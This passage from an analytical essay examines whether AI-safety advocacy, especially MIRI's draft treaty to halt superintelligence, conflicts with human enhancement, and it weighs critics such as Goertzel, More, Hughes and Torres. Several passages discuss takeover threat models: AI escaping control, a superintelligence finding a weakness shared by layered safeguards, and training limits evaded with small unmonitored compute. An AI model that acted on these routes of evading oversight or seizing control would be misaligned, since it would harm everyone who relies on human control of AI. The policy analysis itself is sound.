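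Better cryonics could help in a similar way, and Bostrom named it alongside longevity medicine when a reader suggested it. At a 20% AI risk, another year of delay normally has to cut that risk by 1.9 percentage points to be justified. If someone who dies during the wait has a 50% chance of revival after a successful launch, the required cut falls to 0.9 points, the same as if medicine had halved their risk of death. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance existing methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up, and he expects more people would accept treatments for ageing.

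Such treatments would have to reach billions of people to make the average person much more willing to wait for AI. An expensive therapy for a few patients would change only those patients' willingness to wait. If governments could make it widely available, the people with the strongest personal reasons to hurry AI would feel much less urgency. Bostrom thinks that if people became safe from both early death and the collapse of civilisation, their own interests would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace of AI development".

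## What a halt on advanced AI would stop, and whether the same caution would cover enhancement

Life extension can make people more patient about AI only if a halt on AI doesn't also halt life extension. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, is the most detailed plan for a halt. It contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles that the United States and China would lead. The team calls its numbers best guesses, but the text is specific enough to check whether it would restrict each kind of enhancement.

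### What the agreement would ban

The agreement would ban developing superintelligence "by any means". Nobody knows which step would produce it, so governments would also limit AI training, the computers used for it, and research that makes it more efficient.

Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Governments would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models, but any further training would be limited to 10²³ operations.

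Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. The 16 chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years for 10²⁴. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest a lower limit of about eight in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on their book's website. They admit that this would hamper a few interesting projects, but they prefer that to finding out by accident how large a data centre has to be before it is dangerous.

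These limits would not work for long if training kept getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and somebody with 16 chips could train it in three days without telling anyone. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips. *Why a research ban?*, also on the book's website, guesses that making it illegal to publish better algorithms would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and leaves the rest to police and intelligence agencies.

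### What would happen to work on enhancement

The agreement would affect enhancement only through the computers and AI that researchers use. None of its fifteen articles restricts clinical trials, gene therapy, embryo selection or brain surgery.

| Work | Likely effect of the agreement |
|---|---|
| Clinical trials, gene therapy, embryo selection | No direct restriction |
| Drug design with specialised AI | Allowed, but large training runs need approval |
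| Drug design with general-purpose AI | Existing models only |
| Mapping the brain's wiring | Allowed at first, with possible restrictions later |
| Running a human emulation | Only in a monitored facility, if at all |
| Using the brain's learning methods to improve general AI | Restricted |

Embryo selection doesn't need very powerful computers. If a laboratory had data on a million genetic variants in each of 500,000 people, going through the whole dataset a million times to work out a predictive score would take roughly 10¹⁸ operations, a ten-thousandth of the amount at which monitoring begins. The software that interprets signals from a brain implant would probably fall below the limits too.

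The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would permit and encourage AI research for specific uses, including drug discovery and medical diagnosis. Its technical body could also let supervised medical projects exceed the usual training limit, although either the United States or China could veto the exemption. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that he doesn't consider today's chatbots, self-driving cars or protein-folding programs an existential danger. He accepted that a halt would still mean giving up some benefits, because nobody can tell exactly where the danger begins.

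### Brain research under a halt

The agreement would affect brain research more than medicine. Its notes name connectomics (the mapping of the brain's wiring) and brain-inspired AI as fields that governments might later restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues observe that people learn from far less data than current AI systems need, which suggests that much better algorithms exist. A neuroscientist who discovered how the brain does this might therefore have found an algorithm that the agreement is meant to keep from AI developers. The draft provides for secure ways to report and contain such accidental discoveries.

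A halt could affect brain researchers even if it didn't ban their work. Inspectors might interview people who work close to restricted topics, keep track of their jobs, or place auditors in their organisations. Most neuroscientists would probably never meet an inspector, but fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so even a few of them switching to other subjects would noticeably affect the field.

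The limits on hardware would also affect emulation. One analyst estimated that a human emulation would need 20,000 high-end chips, more than a thousand times as many as people could own without monitoring. The draft would allow supervisors to restrict how fast chips exchange data, because training an AI model takes much faster connections than using one. But an emulation's chips would have to exchange signals constantly, so the restriction could slow the emulation down or make it impossible to run. Restrictions on research into more efficient AI chips might also keep the cost of running an emulation near the analyst's figure of $40,000 an hour.

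The training limits would matter less to a team that could copy everything it needed from a scan, because copying isn't training. A team that trained a model to fill in what the scan missed would need approval if the training used enough computing power.

This is awkward for Soares and Yudkowsky, who have suggested pursuing uploading during a halt. The draft treaty's exemptions name safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but not emulation. The technical body could add emulation to the list, but unless it did, a treaty that MIRI wrote to stop superintelligence could hold back one of the enhancements that MIRI's best-known figures want most.

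### Why medical AI is hard to separate from general AI

A commenter on *The costs of caution* argued that people can slow down dangerous AI without slowing down medicine, because the danger comes from systems like large language models and medical AI doesn't resemble them. AlphaFold, the protein-folding program, is a good example, since nobody worries that it will write software or make plans.

The distinction is less clear when a general-purpose model does the medical work. Suppose a drug company uses a language model to design proteins and asks permission to train a better one purely for that job. Under the draft, the answer depends on whether the project would advance general abilities. If the model designs proteins by reasoning and coding, training it to do this better may also make it better at AI research. A regulator would have to choose between denying medicine a useful tool and possibly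 letting developers get around the halt. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that telling benign AI from dangerous AI is one of the hard parts of checking that countries comply.

Starting with a specialised system might only postpone the problem. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* describes how a very cautious project might try to build an AI with knowledge of medicine and little else. A weak AI would translate only the biological facts in medical papers into a special-purpose language. The researchers would then train a second AI on those facts, so that it learned nothing directly about programming, human psychology or the people who might switch it off. They would abandon the project at the first warning sign, rather than adjust the system until the sign disappeared.

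MIRI thinks such a project might produce cures for cancer and many age-related disorders before any warning sign appeared. But it doesn't think the AI could keep improving at medicine without becoming more generally intelligent, because "the facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world". MIRI would trust no more than about ten people to run the project, and it doesn't think governments should take its word for who they are. It advises shutting the project down.

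The exemption for medicine in MIRI's draft treaty is limited. MIRI would allow narrow medical tools, but it would give up a chance of curing age-related diseases if that required building a powerful medical AI. Bourgon warned that an AI better than any human at developing cancer cures could also design biological weapons.

Biologists could keep using existing general-purpose models, but perhaps not as freely as the draft treaty suggests. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that using existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that if developers trained models whose use could, governments would have to control the use of models as well as the training of new ones. Models have become far more capable since, so a treaty signed today might need those stricter controls.

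### How long medicine would take without more advanced AI

In online debates about a halt, some supporters have said that longevity research could make wonderful progress without general AI. Others have replied that humans working alone would take many decades to achieve even modest gains. One participant thought a world free of ageing might be 50 to 100 years away with superintelligence, but more than a thousand years away if governments paused AI. He doubted that human doctors could ever safely perform procedures as complicated as replacing most of a patient's body or editing the genes in every organ.

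Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes a well-known prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. If he is right, a long halt would be a great loss to anyone hoping to benefit from that progress.

One reason to doubt such a large speed-up is that medical data takes time to collect. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity* points out that AI companies had billions of examples of art, music and writing to train on, and argues that their success with these doesn't show that AI could easily solve longevity. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* argues that AlphaFold's developers could learn from protein structures that biologists had already worked out, but much of the data on cancer doesn't exist yet, and researchers can produce it only as fast as living things age.

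How long a halt would delay a treatment for ageing depends on how much of the development time is spent waiting for results and how much existing AI speeds up research. As a rough example, suppose the treatment would take 60 years without AI, half of that on research and half waiting to see how animals and patients age. If advanced AI made the research ten times faster but couldn't shorten the waiting, the treatment would take 33 years. Under a halt, if existing AI doubled the speed of research, it would take 45 years, a delay of 12 years. If all 60 years were research and existing AI didn't help, the delay would be 54 years.

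A superintelligence might also shorten the wait, for instance by finding early signs of whether a treatment will work. The delay caused by a halt would then be longer than 12 years. But a halt would not necessarily stop ageing research or return it to twentieth-century methods.

### The argument from consistency

Some people who want to stop AI also want to stop enhancement. One participant in an online discussion of MIRI's strategy wrote that AI and life extension both come from rejecting our natural limits, and that large-scale gene editing and brain augmentation also carry a high risk of extinction. This person thought humanity should settle for healthy lives of 70 or 80 years. A supporter of enhancement could accept the comparison but conclude that something must be wrong with caution about AI if it also leads people to oppose enhancement.

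The argument has two premises:

1. Governments should ban any technology that might cause a catastrophe until somebody shows that it is safe.
2. Gene editing, brain interfaces and uploading might each cause a catastrophe.

It follows that governments should ban all three. The second premise is hard to deny, because anyone with enough imagination can describe a catastrophe from almost any technology. Anyone who wants to ban AI because of the first premise will therefore find it hard to reject a ban on all three.

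But Scher and colleagues don't rely on the first premise. They write that bans are usually not the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, and that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think humanity could probably survive even some very serious consequences of AI, including wars, biological attacks and economic collapse. They make an exception for superintelligence because it could permanently disempower everyone. Bourgon doesn't hold the premise either. He thinks it was a tragedy that governments slowed down nuclear power, because their reasons didn't justify losing such large benefits.

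The case made by Scher and colleagues needs only the narrower premise that governments should ban a technology if there is a serious chance that a single failure would harm everyone, happen too fast for people to stop, and leave nobody able to try again. They think superintelligence meets all these conditions. Once AI systems can do AI research, they might produce far more capable systems within months or a few years. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of such a failure unacceptable.

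There is a good reason for these conditions that has nothing to do with AI, though a critic might suspect they were chosen to single it out. We make most technologies safe by fixing what goes wrong, as we did with aeroplanes, and that works only if somebody survives the first serious failure.

One of Bourgon's examples complicates this reply. He offered the taboo on germline engineering as a model for AI, to show that restraint doesn't require a police state. He said that tens of thousands of people have the skills to do germline engineering, but hardly anyone does, because scientists who are caught lose their funding and their colleagues shun them. Germline engineering is also Benson-Tilsen's main hope for making people much more intelligent. Bourgon isn't contradicting himself, since someone can admire how well a taboo works and still want to end it. But if scientists keep this taboo, much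 of the plan to solve alignment with enhanced children can't go ahead.

### Which enhancements could fail in the same way

Most enhancements affect one person at a time. If an injection meant to rejuvenate old cells caused cancer in three of the first twelve patients, that would be dreadful for them, but doctors would stop the trial and everybody else would be safe. A faulty brain implant would harm the patients who had it, and surgeons could stop fitting it. Life extension could have slower effects on society, such as keeping a dictator in power for centuries, but his subjects would have a long time to respond.

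Inherited changes are harder to reverse. Suppose doctors edit one copy of a gene in each of 1,000 embryos and discover a serious side effect twenty years later. If each of these people has two children, and each child has an even chance of inheriting the edit, there will be about 1,000 carriers in the next generation too. The harm could last a very long time, but it wouldn't spread through the population in a few months, and doctors could stop making the edit. Such lasting harm is a good reason for careful trials and strict rules about consent, but not for thinking that the first mistake would wipe out humanity.

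Enhanced people could still cause a catastrophe indirectly by building a dangerous AI. That possibility gives governments a reason to enforce the halt on AI, and perhaps to delay enhancement if they can't enforce it, but it doesn't show that enhanced people are themselves as dangerous as a superintelligence.

Fast emulations come closest to raising the same worries as superintelligence, because their owners could copy them and speed them up. A thousand copies running at a thousand times normal speed would together gain a million years of experience in one calendar year. If they turned against everyone else, people might have very little time to respond.

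Even well-meaning emulations might be dangerous. In an online discussion, one participant argued that the nicest person in the world, if made superintelligent and left to run for millions of subjective years, could easily destroy everyone by accident, perhaps in a physics experiment. Another replied that such a mind would also be much better at avoiding mistakes. One suggestion in the discussion was to upload many people with different values and enhance them all slowly, so that none became far more powerful than the others.

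Which of them is right depends largely on how quickly the emulations learn from experience. Suppose each year of experience initially carries a one in a million chance of a fatal accident. If that chance never fell, the thousand copies would have a 63% chance of causing a fatal accident in their first calendar year. If it halved with every thousand years of experience, the total risk would not be much more than 0.2%, however long they ran. Nobody knows how quickly the chance would fall, and people might not be able to find out by trial and error.

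Anyone who wants to halt AI because it is fast, irreversible and allows no second try should also want strict limits on fast emulations. The draft treaty may already contain them. It defines AI as a computational system that does tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, which includes emulations. It defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A large group of fast emulations might also fit that definition, and the treaty would then ban them even if each began as a copy of a kind and sensible person. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, but they were thinking of harmless programs like spellcheckers, not emulations.

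The case for banning a single emulation that runs no faster than a person is much weaker. The emulation would start with roughly human abilities, and its makers would have time to notice a problem and pause it. Governments could allow such emulations while limiting how many copies anyone could run and how fast, and relax the limits as they learned more. They would have to enforce the limits, because an owner with enough chips could turn one slow emulation into a thousand fast ones.

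## How critics have described the relationship

Critics who want superintelligence soon have accused the Singularity Institute, later called MIRI, of keeping longer lives from people who need them, while critics who never want it built have accused the organisation of wanting it too much. Hardly any of them say that the organisation considers enhancement bad in itself, although the general accusation that it opposes enhancement somewhat suggests this.

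### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", worked with the Singularity Institute before he criticised it. In 2008 the institute and his company provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, and he became the institute's director of research. The institute lost interest in OpenCog after its leadership changed, and he gave up the title but remained an adviser. When he blogged about his work in 2010, readers influenced by the institute wrote that they hoped the work would fail. One told him that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety amounted to committing the Holocaust.

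Goertzel answered in an essay that appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, or IEET, a transhumanist think tank. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the belief that anyone who builds advanced general AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He agreed that this could happen. But he had never seen a careful argument that it was likely, so he assembled one himself from four premises:

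1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself too fast for people to stop it.
4. Unless its designers have proved it friendly, such an AI will probably not respect people's right to exist.

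He found the first premise plausible and doubted the rest. Human values have changed a great deal over the centuries, which he took as a sign that they are robust. He also expected AI to approach the dangerous level gradually. He doubted that anyone could prove a real machine safe, because the proof would rest on a theory of physics that scientists might later revise and because nobody knows how to turn "friendliness" into a formula.

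A reader objected that Goertzel had misstated the second premise. The reader argued that the main difficulty is giving a machine even roughly human values in the first place, and that programmers tend to underestimate this difficulty. In the reader's view, the history of human values doesn't help with it, because each generation inherited much the same brain as the last.

*Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel's 2025 response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gave a better answer. He argued that developers will start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some people, rather than pick a mind at random, and that training already influences how language models behave. He added that intelligence and kindness tend to go together, since mammals are both cleverer and warmer than reptiles. That comparison is weak, because mammals may owe their warmth to raising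 helpless young, which an AI has never had to do. The point about training is stronger, but influencing a system's behaviour is much easier than making sure of its goals.

Goertzel connects his argument to enhancement at the end of the 2010 essay. He wants to become a "transhuman superbeing" and wants everyone else to have the chance, though he wouldn't force it on anyone. He expects advanced AI to cure diseases and greatly extend life. So he reverses the Holocaust remark, saying that if people avoid creating beneficial AI because of speculative fears, "you're killing my grandma".

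One criticism is that slowing AI delays enhancement. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012) begins with a list of points on which Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, seemed to agree. The first two were that involuntary death is bad and the right technology can prevent it, and that merging with technology can enhance people. Goertzel therefore had no grounds to accuse the institute of disliking long life, and he did not do so.

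The argument about his grandmother can't settle whether to build the AI, because if the Scary Idea is true, building it kills her too. The decision depends on how great the danger is, and Goertzel proposed a way to find out. Researchers would build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide what to do next, which he allowed might include pausing. He thought any pause should come after the experiments, whereas the institute's supporters feared that one of the early systems would escape control before anybody had learned enough from it.

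Goertzel also argued that refusing to build AI is dangerous, because unaided humans may be unable to manage the other technologies they are inventing. Bostrom makes a similar point in his 2026 paper, describing the choice as one "between different risky trajectories", though that doesn't show which trajectory is safer.

In 2010 Goertzel was glad that so few people believed the Scary Idea. By September 2026 he was writing about senators, foreign ministries and stock markets reacting to it. Amodei had just called on the leading laboratories to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had quickly added their names. Goertzel (2026) treats the proposal as dubious in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. He had explained the year before that his main worry about such campaigns is that fear will drive development underground or hand control of AI to a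 small elite, a worry that does not depend on caring about enhancement.

### Five million lives a month

One criticism, attributed to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, is that each month of delay to AI causes five million deaths. That is roughly the number of people who die in a month, since 170,000 deaths a day for 30 days comes to 5.1 million. The figure therefore assumes that AI would prevent all deaths worldwide, whatever their cause, from the day it arrived.

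Suppose instead that AI could prevent two thirds of deaths, that half the people who needed the treatments got them, and that there was a 20% chance of the AI killing everybody first. A month's delay would then cost

5.1 million × 2/3 × 1/2 × 0.8 ≈ 1.4 million lives.

That is still an appalling loss, and people who favour delay should say so. But extinction would kill eight billion people. Even with the full five million deaths, a month's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. The slogan leaves out the lives that delay could save.

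Accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, make a moral criticism. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that deaths AI could have prevented, had people not held it back, are a form of murder. But if failing to bring about a cure counts as murder, then an investor who funds social media instead of medicine is also a murderer, as is a developer whose haste gets people killed. Andreessen therefore needs a reason other than the number of deaths to blame only the people who urge caution.

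The British futurist David Wood has often heard people who have lost patience with ageing research argue for superintelligence as a "hail Mary" pass. On his blog, he answers that rushing makes AI more dangerous because developers skip safety evaluations. Superintelligence may also not be enough. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity* argues that it would need detailed, reliable medical data on people of different ages, ethnic groups and states of health, and that privacy laws would make these data hard to get. If that is right, someone worried about her grandmother could do a lot of good by helping to collect the data now, which a halt on AI would not prevent.

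### Max More and the objection to a pause

Max More, who helped found the organised transhumanist movement, published an essay in 2023 that contrasted "existential opportunity" with existential risk. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, complained that More gave readers only two options, stopping advanced AI or rushing towards it. Wood wanted a third option, in which people take time to find a safe route to the same benefits.

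More replied underneath that he had never proposed to rush. He wanted the law to hold the makers and users of AI responsible for harm, through liability, product recalls and insurance, and he pointed out that these measures would slow AI down compared with doing nothing. If they delayed a cure by a month, as many people would die as from any other month's delay. A transhumanist can evidently accept some delay for the sake of safety without betraying transhumanism, so More and MIRI disagree about how much delay the danger justifies.

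They disagree about the means too. More's measures mostly work after something has gone wrong, and if a company killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue it. Insurance doesn't solve this, because an insurer can't lose more than its assets and so has little reason to charge extra for a risk of extinction. Wood therefore distinguishes local "harm", from which people can learn, from worldwide "ruin", which calls for precautions beforehand. More answered that central regulators nearly always end up doing damage, and gave America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the classic example. Bourgon, who wants the halt, also regrets what governments did to nuclear power, so he and More could agree about regulators and still disagree about superintelligence.

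Some of their disagreement is about how to combine risks. More's essay listed eight conditions, taken from the writer Rohit Krishnan, that would all have to hold for AI to destroy humanity, including that the AI is uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all eight hold is 0.4% when each has a 50% chance, and 43% when each has a 90% chance. But they are unlikely to be independent, since an AI that can improve itself is probably harder to control, and multiplying their chances would then understate the danger.

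Wood thought it was wrong to multiply the probabilities, because AI can lead to catastrophe by many routes, including hacking, design flaws and clashes between AI systems. With five independent routes at 5% each, the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%. More admitted he had been uneasy about multiplying and agreed that adding made sense for the full range of dangers, but he still preferred his own approach for the scenario in which a superintelligence takes over.

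On 9 January 2026 More debated Yudkowsky online, along with Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, another founder of the movement. The organisers, the Human+ AI Project, had already published their criticism that Yudkowsky treats a possible disaster as inevitable and relies on metaphors that ignore the feedback and oversight real systems receive. More stressed the danger of not using advanced AI, arguing that ageing is killing everyone alive.

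Several speakers wanted layers of imperfect safeguards, which they compared to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. This model works well for accidents but poorly for an intelligent opponent, because a superintelligence would look for a weakness that all the layers share. If five layers each miss one dangerous act in five and their misses are unrelated, only one act in 3,125 gets through. If all five miss the same acts, one in five gets through.

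Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer places himself in the transhumanist camp, describes the evening as a clash between transhumanists and "doomers". The labels are misleading, because Yudkowsky came out of the same mailing list as the others and still holds the hopes he shared with them. The writer also reports that Yudkowsky was sceptical when somebody proposed that people should augment their brains or merge with AI to evolve alongside it. Yudkowsky doesn't oppose enhancement, and still wants enhanced people to work on alignment during a halt, but he doubts that they could keep pace with AI.

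A writer for the Lifeboat Foundation goes further than More and calls Bostrom's whole idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because Bostrom focuses on the threat in a radical change rather than the opportunity. The writer also thinks superintelligence is much more likely to eliminate a large part of humanity than all of it. That may be true, but transhumanists want people to be free to improve their own lives, which gives them no reason to welcome a gamble that could kill a large part of humanity.

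### Hughes and the standing ovations

James Hughes, a sociologist who ran the IEET, made almost the opposite complaint in July 2010. In a message to the think tank's mailing list on existential risk, he described a subculture split in two. One half, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, believed AI would solve all of mankind's problems. The other, around the Singularity Institute, was about 75% certain that AI would annihilate everyone, yet it invited the first group to its conferences and gave them standing ovations. Hughes thought that people who really believed in such a danger would be waging a desperate political and military struggle to stop the research.

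He could have added that the institute had helped to pay for some of it, since it had put money into OpenCog two years earlier. Goertzel remembers a similar oddity from 2000, when Yudkowsky visited his company to suggest that it might stop building general AI, and also showed him a new programming language intended for creating it. (MIRI dates its turn to safety to around 2003, so either Yudkowsky had doubts earlier than that or Goertzel has the visit slightly wrong.)

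One person who replied to Hughes put the chance of death by AI at 75% or more, but saw no contradiction in both hoping for AI and dreading it, because an AI with the right goals might solve nearly every problem and one with the wrong goals might kill everyone. This answers the charge that the beliefs are inconsistent, but Hughes's complaint about conduct is harder to answer. The same person said that nobody could hold off AI indefinitely, and that a world that managed to would probably end badly in some other way. Someone else thought it wise to stay friendly with AI researchers, who would otherwise become more secretive.

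Other participants were less comfortable. One wrote that if a struggle gained even a little time to build a safe AI, it would seem to be a duty, and that perhaps nobody wanted to advertise this. Another guessed that a ban could gain ten years, and that similar political effort could greatly speed up uploading. But politicians, this commenter thought, would probably act only when the danger was so close that a ban would be worse than useless.

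The doubters may have had a point, as a hypothetical calculation shows. If the risk is 75%, and a campaign has a one in five chance of winning a ban that lowers it to 60%, the campaign reduces the risk by three percentage points on average. In a world of eight billion people, that is an expected 240 million lives saved. The institute's defenders therefore needed a stronger argument than that a ban was unlikely. They had to show that campaigning would backfire or that the same effort would do more good elsewhere. In 2010, many of them believed that research on Friendly AI would do more good.

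MIRI has since come to support much of what Hughes demanded. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in March 2023 that he had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought its demands were too weak. MIRI then made an international halt one of its main objectives. At the debate in January 2026, Yudkowsky called for a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He said he would count the policy a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war.

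This is close to the struggle that Hughes described, so his criticism no longer applies. He may still have been wrong in 2010, because Yudkowsky then thought worldwide agreement was impossible, and it wasn't inconsistent of him not to attempt something he thought impossible. The institute's grant to OpenCog is harder to defend, since doubting that one can stop a project is no reason to help fund it, unless the institute hoped to make it safer from the inside.

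Hughes assumed that fear of AI should lead people to fight AI research, but he made none of the five claims in Section 1. The institute could have done as he asked and still supported every kind of enhancement. The person who hoped for a ten-year ban wanted to spend the time on uploading.

### Torres and the footnote

The philosopher Émile Torres objects that AI safety is thoroughly transhumanist. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, longtermism and five related movements. In the Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding their aims from readers of their book. Torres says they want superintelligence "ASAP" and care about the survival of our species only as a step towards digital minds that will replace it.

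Torres supports the first accusation by citing a footnote in a 2024 MIRI report, where MIRI writes that failing to build smarter-than-human systems "someday" would be tragic and that it wants humanity to build them, "but only once we know how to do so safely". The footnote to the January 2024 strategy update takes the same position in stronger words.

The footnote supports half of Torres's reading. Torres is right that MIRI does not want a permanent ban, though a reader who saw only the book's title might think it did. But in the footnote MIRI sets a condition and no date. By that condition, it would choose a superintelligence in 2085 with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone over one in 2035 with a 10% chance. Torres does mention that Yudkowsky and Soares don't think humanity is ready. With that qualification, "as quickly as possible" means only "as soon as it is safe", and the two men suspect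 that this will take a generation of people smarter than they are. The phrase would have been a fair description of Yudkowsky's plan in 1999.

Torres has better evidence for the second accusation. Yudkowsky told the interviewer Daniel Faggella that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, though he added that we don't face this choice. The remark still matters because many people who support a halt would refuse the trade under any conditions. But it has little bearing on the halt, since Yudkowsky expects today's methods to produce an AI that kills everyone and neither cares about others of its kind nor has fun.

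Torres also distinguishes two kinds of extinction. In "terminal extinction" our species dies out, whether or not anything follows it. In "final extinction" it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares object only to final extinction. But terminal extinction covers very different events. It would include everyone freely choosing enhancement over several centuries until the last unmodified human died peacefully in old age, and it would also include a massacre by machines that then prospered. Someone could accept the peaceful transition and be horrified by the massacre. To show that Yudkowsky doesn't hold that view, Torres needs evidence that he would replace people against their will.

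The closest thing to it is Yudkowsky's remark that people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park. He was speculating about a distant future in which the planet might be spared from being taken apart for sentimental reasons. He did not say where the people would go or whether they could refuse. In the same conversation, he saw the case for letting a living person choose eternal youth and turn down brain upgrades.

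He was much less tolerant about children. He wondered whether it would be ethical to have an ordinary child once people could have a transhuman one, and compared it to deliberately having "a very crippled child". The charge of eugenics has real force here. His 2007 argument about the brother and sister presented enhancement as something parents might welcome, but the later remark makes declining it look like a wrong done to the child. Governments have turned moral judgements of this kind into laws before, and sterilised people under them. A person can support voluntary enhancement and still find the comparison ugly and dangerous.

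Critics raised a similar objection to the 2023 letter that Yudkowsky declined to sign. According to Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, they noted that many of the letter's backers were longtermists and traced longtermism's roots to the eugenics movement. An idea's origins are a reason to examine it carefully, but they don't show whether six months without larger AI models would be good or bad.

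In a conversation published by Mindplex with R. U. Sirius, a former editor of the transhumanist magazine *h+*, Torres argued that talk of existential risk had changed what people find most terrible about extinction, from the deaths of eight billion people to the lost potential. Sirius was surprised to hear this described as transhumanism. He remembered a movement that mostly talked about life extension and other enhancements, and in which uploaded "mind children" were a remote speculation. Yudkowsky, however, has said that a future of posthuman minds "was always the point" for people who had been involved for a long time. Sirius and Yudkowsky may differ because they knew different transhumanists.

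Torres wants to ban superintelligence permanently, arguing that nobody could keep control of a system that keeps rewriting itself. If that is true, the ban is justified whatever one thinks of enhancement. But Torres also objects to a posthuman future that goes according to plan, which comes close to claiming that enhancement is bad in itself. Torres does not attribute that claim to AI safety, and instead criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for believing the opposite.

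### Conservative allies

Some conservatives oppose advanced AI because they see it as part of transhumanism. At the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley argued that Americanism and the "transhumanist revolution" cannot coexist. Like Kass, these critics think trying to surpass human nature is wrong or degrading, so they would object even to a superintelligence that did exactly what its makers wanted. Transhumanists have also debated them. Humanity+'s *Philosophy* announces an October 2023 event at which More, Vita-More and others were to debate Joe Allen, who covers transhumanism for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme. In September 2025, More was still using his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, to accuse conservative-leaning writers of misrepresenting the movement.

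AI safety supporters and these conservatives can want the same law for different reasons, and they have begun to work together. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who writes about AI risk for effective altruists, spoke at the same Washington conference and urged conservatives to oppose superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Bannon, five Nobel laureates, an adviser to the Pope, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex signed it.

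The statement that the conservatives signed does not condemn enhancement. The signatories ask for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Bannon therefore signed something weaker than the permanent ban that Torres wants. In its announcement, the institute looked forward to a "pro-human AI renaissance" built on AI tools. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre said that many people want powerful AI for science and medicine, according to SpaceDaily, and he objected to companies racing towards AI "designed to replace people".

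It is harder to judge whether the alliance has led safety groups to say less about enhancement. The statement doesn't mention enhancement, but a text meant for both a transhumanist and a bishop has to leave out anything either would refuse to sign. Torres complains that Yudkowsky and Soares kept their transhumanism out of a book for the general public. Yet they openly appealed on the book's website, where conservative allies could see it, for money and scientists to make humans smarter. Neither MIRI nor the Future of Life Institute appears to have turned against enhancement since.

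A political bargain would best test whether putting AI safety first means opposing human enhancement. Suppose enough conservative senators offered to vote for a halt on superintelligence if the same bill permanently banned germline engineering. An organisation that puts AI safety first might well accept, and so help outlaw an enhancement it had nothing against. Most safety groups would regret the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares would also lose the enhanced people they hope will solve alignment, so they would have reason to insist on a halt without the ban.

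### Charges that can't all be true

Goertzel and Torres give contradictory accounts of the same book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Goertzel says the pair treat beneficial superintelligence as impossible, while Torres says they believe in it and long for it. Torres is right on this point, as the footnote shows. One of Goertzel's readers corrected him, noting that the book's claim is about AI built with "anything remotely like current technologies".

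Torres's claim that MIRI wants superintelligence as quickly as possible contradicts the accelerationists' charge that MIRI would let elderly people die by delaying it. MIRI is campaigning for a halt that could last decades, so the accelerationists describe its policy more accurately, although they often leave out the reason for it.

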